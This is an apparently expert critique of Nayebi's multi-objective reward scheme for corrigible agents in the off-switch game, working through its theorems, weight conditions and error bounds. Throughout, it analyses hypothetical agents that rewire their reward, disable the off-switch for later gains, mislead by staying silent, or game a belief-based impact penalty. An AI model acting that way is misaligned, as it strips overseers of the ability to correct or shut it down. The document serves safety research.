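Carey and Everitt's conditions describe a safe policy but don't specify what designers should reward so that A adopts one. Nayebi proposes rewards for a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which A can send messages to H. A receives separate scores for waiting, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task, with larger weights on the earlier objectives. The argument for waiting holds whatever H and A can see, but the arguments for truthfulness and low impact have problems when A cannot see the state.

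### Why a single reward fails

Nayebi first proves an impossibility result about POMDPs with three features:

- One action shuts A down, after which it earns 0 forever.
- Another action rewires A's reward to a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward.
- Some catastrophic states carry a positive reward by mistake.

No single reward function whose discounted sum A maximises can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every such world. If ordinary rewards are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the rewired reward is 2.5, then ordinary work is worth at most 10, shutdown is worth 0 and rewiring is worth 25, so A rewires its reward whenever it can. Nayebi also adds a highly rewarded state that A can reach only through a catastrophe, and A then heads for the catastrophe.

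This proof makes no real use of partial observation. It depends only on the rewards that follow shutdown or rewiring. Splitting the reward into five does not solve the problem by itself either, because A still maximises a single number, their weighted sum. Nayebi replies that the gaps between the weights make the safety objectives dominate the task. That deals with incentives created by the task, but the new agent would still have an incentive to take an action that replaced the whole sum with a large constant. The later theorems rule out such an action by putting a limit on every score.

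### The objectives and their weights

| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | $\alpha_1=7$ |
| Switch access | Minus the change in A's belief that the switch works | $\alpha_2=5$ |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything A says is true, −1 otherwise | $\alpha_3=4$ |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in several auxiliary measures, as A believes them to be | $\alpha_4=3$ |
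| Task | The payoff from the action or from shutdown, between $-B$ and $B$ | $\alpha_5=1$ |

Besides decreasing in order, the weights must satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\alpha_5$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the low-impact score closest to zero that A can receive without scoring exactly zero. In the example, $B$ is 1 and $c_{\min}$ is −1, so A has either no impact or the maximum. The right-hand sides are then 6.5, 2.5 and 2, and the weights satisfy all three conditions.

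Theorem 1 states that every optimal policy for A then waits whenever it can, leaves access to the switch unchanged, says only true things, has no impact penalty and, within those limits, maximises the task payoff. This covers all the 2015 requirements except the one about successors, which needs more than one round.

Nayebi proves this by taking a policy that sometimes breaks a rule, changing only the behaviour that breaks it, and comparing the lowest possible score after the change with the highest possible score before the change.

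| Change | Lowest score after | Highest score before | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait instead of acting or switching off | −1 | −2 | $\Delta_1=1$ |
| While waiting, replace a lie with a truth | 7 | 4 | $\Delta_2=3$ |
| While waiting and truthful, avoid the impact | 10 | 9 | $\Delta_3=1$ |

All three margins are positive, so a policy that breaks a rule can always be improved and is not optimal.

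In Garber and colleagues' game, whether A waits depends on what it and H have each seen. Here A gains 14 points by waiting instead of acting, whatever either of them has seen. Nayebi points out that this removes the reversals in which a better-informed H received fewer requests, and that the result also holds for Wängberg and colleagues' error-prone humans. The first margin is at least 9, larger than the table suggests, because waiting doesn't change what A says and so the truthfulness scores cancel.

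### When trainers learn the objectives

Theorem 2 allows for two kinds of error. Model error, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, is the largest gap between the learned and true weighted scores on any history, meaning any complete record of a round. Control error, $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, is the amount by which A's policy falls short of the best one. The probability that A fails to wait, lies or incurs an impact penalty is at most

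$$(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)$$

With the example weights, the second bracket is 7/3. If the control error is 0.01 and the model error is 0.005, the upper bound on failures is therefore 0.03 × 7/3 = 7%, made up of 3% for not waiting, 1% for lying and 3% for impact.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. Nayebi measures control error by the true score, and under that definition control error alone limits failures to 2.3%. But trainers without the true score can't measure control error this way. If they use the learned score instead, the same argument gives a factor of 2 instead of 4, and a limit of 4.7%.

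Model error is the harder condition to meet. The paper's abstract describes objectives learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error on any history. A learned truth-checker that accepts one false statement among a million equally likely cases has a mean-squared error of only four in a million. But its largest error is 2, which the truthfulness weight turns into 8, and the formula then gives a "probability" of about 75. This matters because A maximises the learned score and so has a reason to seek out the cases that the checker gets wrong.

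Nayebi concluded in the first version of the paper, from July 2025, that the remaining challenge was "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization". Nayebi dropped that sentence from the abstract in November 2025, and the workshop version adds that the results are not "a turn-key solution" for current language models. The original claim is reasonable for deference, since any trainer can see whether A waited, but much less convincing for truthfulness, because more data does not help if nobody can label it correctly.

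### Statements that A cannot check

To score truthfulness in training, trainers must know the hidden state. Nayebi suggests using tests such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers. Trainers could also build simulated rooms and place the vases themselves. Neither method would let them check whether A's report about a real room was true.

The proof of truthfulness also assumes that the agent, A, can tell which of its sentences are false. Nayebi improves a lying policy by replacing every false sentence with a true one or with silence. But A's policy takes only A's observation as input, so A may not know which sentences to replace.

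The example weights are enough to produce a counterexample. A is 95% sure that there is no vase behind the door. A clean delivery is worth 1, a broken vase −1, and a refusal 0. H approves only if A tells her plainly that the doorway is clear.

| A's message | Deference | Truthfulness | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The doorway is clear" | 7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | **11.5** |
| Nothing | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

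A's best choice is to give the assurance, which is false one time in twenty, even though the weights satisfy every condition and A makes no error in learning or planning. A would give it whenever it was more than 90% sure the assurance was true. Raising the truthfulness weight to 100, and the larger weights to match, would move that threshold to about 99.5%, but no finite weight removes the problem. Theorem 2's limit on lying fails for the same reason, but its limit on failing to wait is unaffected.

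If H also accepted "my sensor shows no vase", A would prefer to say that, because it is certainly true and brings the total to 11.9. In slides from January 2026, Nayebi describes the optimality result as independent of H's policy, but it does not hold if H insists on a plain assurance.

Under a truly strict ranking, where no task payoff could outweigh any chance of a falsehood, A could not give the assurance or say anything else it was not certain of. In a discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of the work, a reader raised a related objection. The reader argued that an agent with strictly ranked goals will in practice consider only the top one unless it is certain about everything that affects that goal, because the lower goals matter only in a tie and tiny differences in probability prevent ties. Nayebi answered that the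 safety objectives are one-step tests and that waiting always satisfies the first. This is a good answer for deference, because A knows whether it is waiting, but it does not help with truthfulness, where A may be unsure whether it is passing the test.

### Silence counts as truthful

A also scores +1 for truthfulness if it says nothing. Suppose A knows there is a vase behind the door and that H approves the delivery unless A warns her. If the task score gives 0.5 for a delivery and omits the vase, A totals 11.5 by staying silent and 11 by giving a warning that leads H to refuse. A therefore stays silent and still fully satisfies the truthfulness requirement.

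If the task score for the broken vase were −1, staying silent would give a total of only 10, and A would warn H. So whether A tells H what she needs to know can depend on the lowest-ranked objective, which designers are most likely to get wrong.

Nayebi replies that the low-impact objective blocks true statements that mislead H towards irreversible outcomes. The penalty of 3 would outweigh the 0.5 points for delivery, but only if A believed the vase was there and the designers had chosen auxiliary measures that register its loss. An action that wasted H's money without affecting any of the measures would incur no penalty.

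### A penalty for learning something

The impact measures in earlier work compare states. Nayebi's version compares A's beliefs, so A can calculate it without seeing the state:

$$\text{BeliefAUP}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\left|\mathbb{E}_{b_\varnothing}[u^{(i)}]-\mathbb{E}_{b'}[u^{(i)}]\right|$$

Each $u^{(i)}$ scores a state from 0 to 1. The baseline $b_\varnothing$ is what A expects the world to be like after one step if A does nothing, and $b'$ is A's belief after its move and H's reply. The switch-access objective uses the same formula with a single measure, which is 1 if the switch works and 0 otherwise. In the first version of the paper, the definitions counted the switch as working in every state, so damage to the switch could never affect this objective. The workshop version corrects this.

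The corrected formula treats a change in A's beliefs as if it were a change in the world. Suppose A thinks the switch works with probability 0.9. H has just tested it and will approve the action only if it passed. Her approval raises A's belief to 1, a shift of 0.1, and A loses points although nothing has happened to the switch. Her refusal lowers the belief to 0, a shift of 0.9. The average shift is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so A expects to lose 0.9 points on switch access and, if the switch is the only auxiliary measure, another 0.54 on low impact.

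Nayebi's proof gives waiting a switch-access score of exactly 0 because waiting never disables the switch. But the score compares beliefs about the switch, and H's reply can change A's belief even when the switch is untouched. A still defers despite this error, since waiting starts 14 points ahead and the switch, impact and task scores can reduce that lead by at most 10. However, A now has a reason to choose true messages that make H's reply less informative. Designers could remove this incentive by updating the baseline belief on the same reply before comparing it with A's.

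The formula also penalises improvements. If A is sure the switch is broken, it loses 8 points for an approved repair, because the repair raises its belief that the switch works from 0 to 1. Nayebi intends A to preserve access to the switch rather than increase it, but Soares and colleagues hoped for an agent that would repair broken safety measures.

The third weight condition is hard to meet because beliefs can shift by tiny amounts. If the smallest penalty is 0.01 and $B$ is 1, the low-impact weight must be more than 200 times the task weight. Nayebi suggests either rounding the penalty up to a multiple of some fixed amount or subtracting a threshold and ignoring anything below it. Rounding meets the condition but turns every trivial shift into a noticeable penalty. A threshold of 0.1 would remove the penalty for the approval in the example, but a shift just above the threshold would still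 produce a tiny penalty.

### Several rounds

Theorem 3 extends the result to $T$ rounds with a discount factor $\gamma$. It meets the requirement about successors by assuming that any agent A creates inherits the same five objectives. A may also gain in later rounds by breaking a rule now. If a shut-down agent earns no more points for deference, an A that expects H to press the switch could disable it and collect 7 points for waiting in every later round. At $\gamma$ = 0.9, those points are worth up to 63, while disabling the switch loses at most 24.

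To prevent this, Nayebi requires each margin $\Delta_j$ to exceed

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

With the example weights, $\gamma$ would have to be below 1/41. Nayebi states that larger weights allow any $\gamma$ up to 1/3 when $c_{\min}$ is −1. But raising one weight also raises $\varepsilon_0$ and forces the others up, and the conditions can all be met only if $\gamma$ is below 1/11, which means the agent gives the next round less than a tenth of the weight of the present one. Nayebi proposes clipping rewards for higher values of $\gamma$. Clipping the task reward cannot help, because the limit of 1/11 applies even if that reward is almost zero, and clipping the whole score would reduce the safety margins too. The reader who objected to strict rankings accepted that the formal scheme works but thought it would be hard to build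 an AI that was short-sighted enough.

The probability of any failure over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+\frac{4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^3\frac1{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0}\right)\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}\right)$$

This limit grows only in proportion to the errors, as Nayebi emphasises, but each extra round multiplies it by more than 11. For example, weights of 30, 15, 14, 13 and 1 satisfy the conditions at $\gamma$ = 0.05. With these weights and the same errors as before, the limit is 1.9% for one round, 39% for two and over 100% for three.

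Nayebi also models a gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If A breaks no rules, the theorem bounds the probability that the meter ever passes 0.5 in 100 rounds at 99.9%, which is too weak to offer much assurance. The guarantee that H benefits over many rounds is weaker still. It requires the lowest expected task payoff on any rule-abiding history to be at least $B$, the highest payoff possible, and even then it holds only if there is no error. This is because the proof cautiously assumes that immediate shutdown could have been worth $B$ in every round. A version for cases in which shutdown is worth 0 would be much less demanding.

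A third party could also overwrite A's objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program could also decide whether any given computer program eventually stops, which is impossible. To check an agent over a fixed number of steps, Nayebi proposes simulating it repeatedly and passing it if the estimated violation rate is below 25%. An agent that violated corrigibility in 10% of runs would usually pass, although the formal definition of "safe" requires a rate of zero.

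### What certain deference costs

An agent that always waits can leave H worse off if it cannot tell her what it knows, as in the File Deletion Game.

The deference score also discourages A from switching itself off. In one of Nayebi's proofs, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and H approves every request. A waits, receives approval and earns −2, although it could have limited the loss to −1 by switching itself off. Nayebi uses this to show that a corrigible agent can still be harmful. To show that a beneficial agent can fail to be corrigible, Nayebi describes one that disables its switch and then does something useful.

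If H is vigilant and shutdown is harmless on average, her expected payoff is at least 0. With the learning errors in the earlier example, this lower bound falls to −0.07. H's knowledge no longer affects whether A asks her, but it still affects how good her answer is.

Nayebi's game does not count the time H spends reviewing requests. If A asked before each of 1,000 commands a day and she spent ten seconds on each, she would need nearly three hours, and she might well start approving requests without reading them. Guaranteed deference is most valuable when H knows about a serious harm that the task score omits. She could reasonably approve whole classes of routine, easily undone commands in advance and save her attention for the rest.
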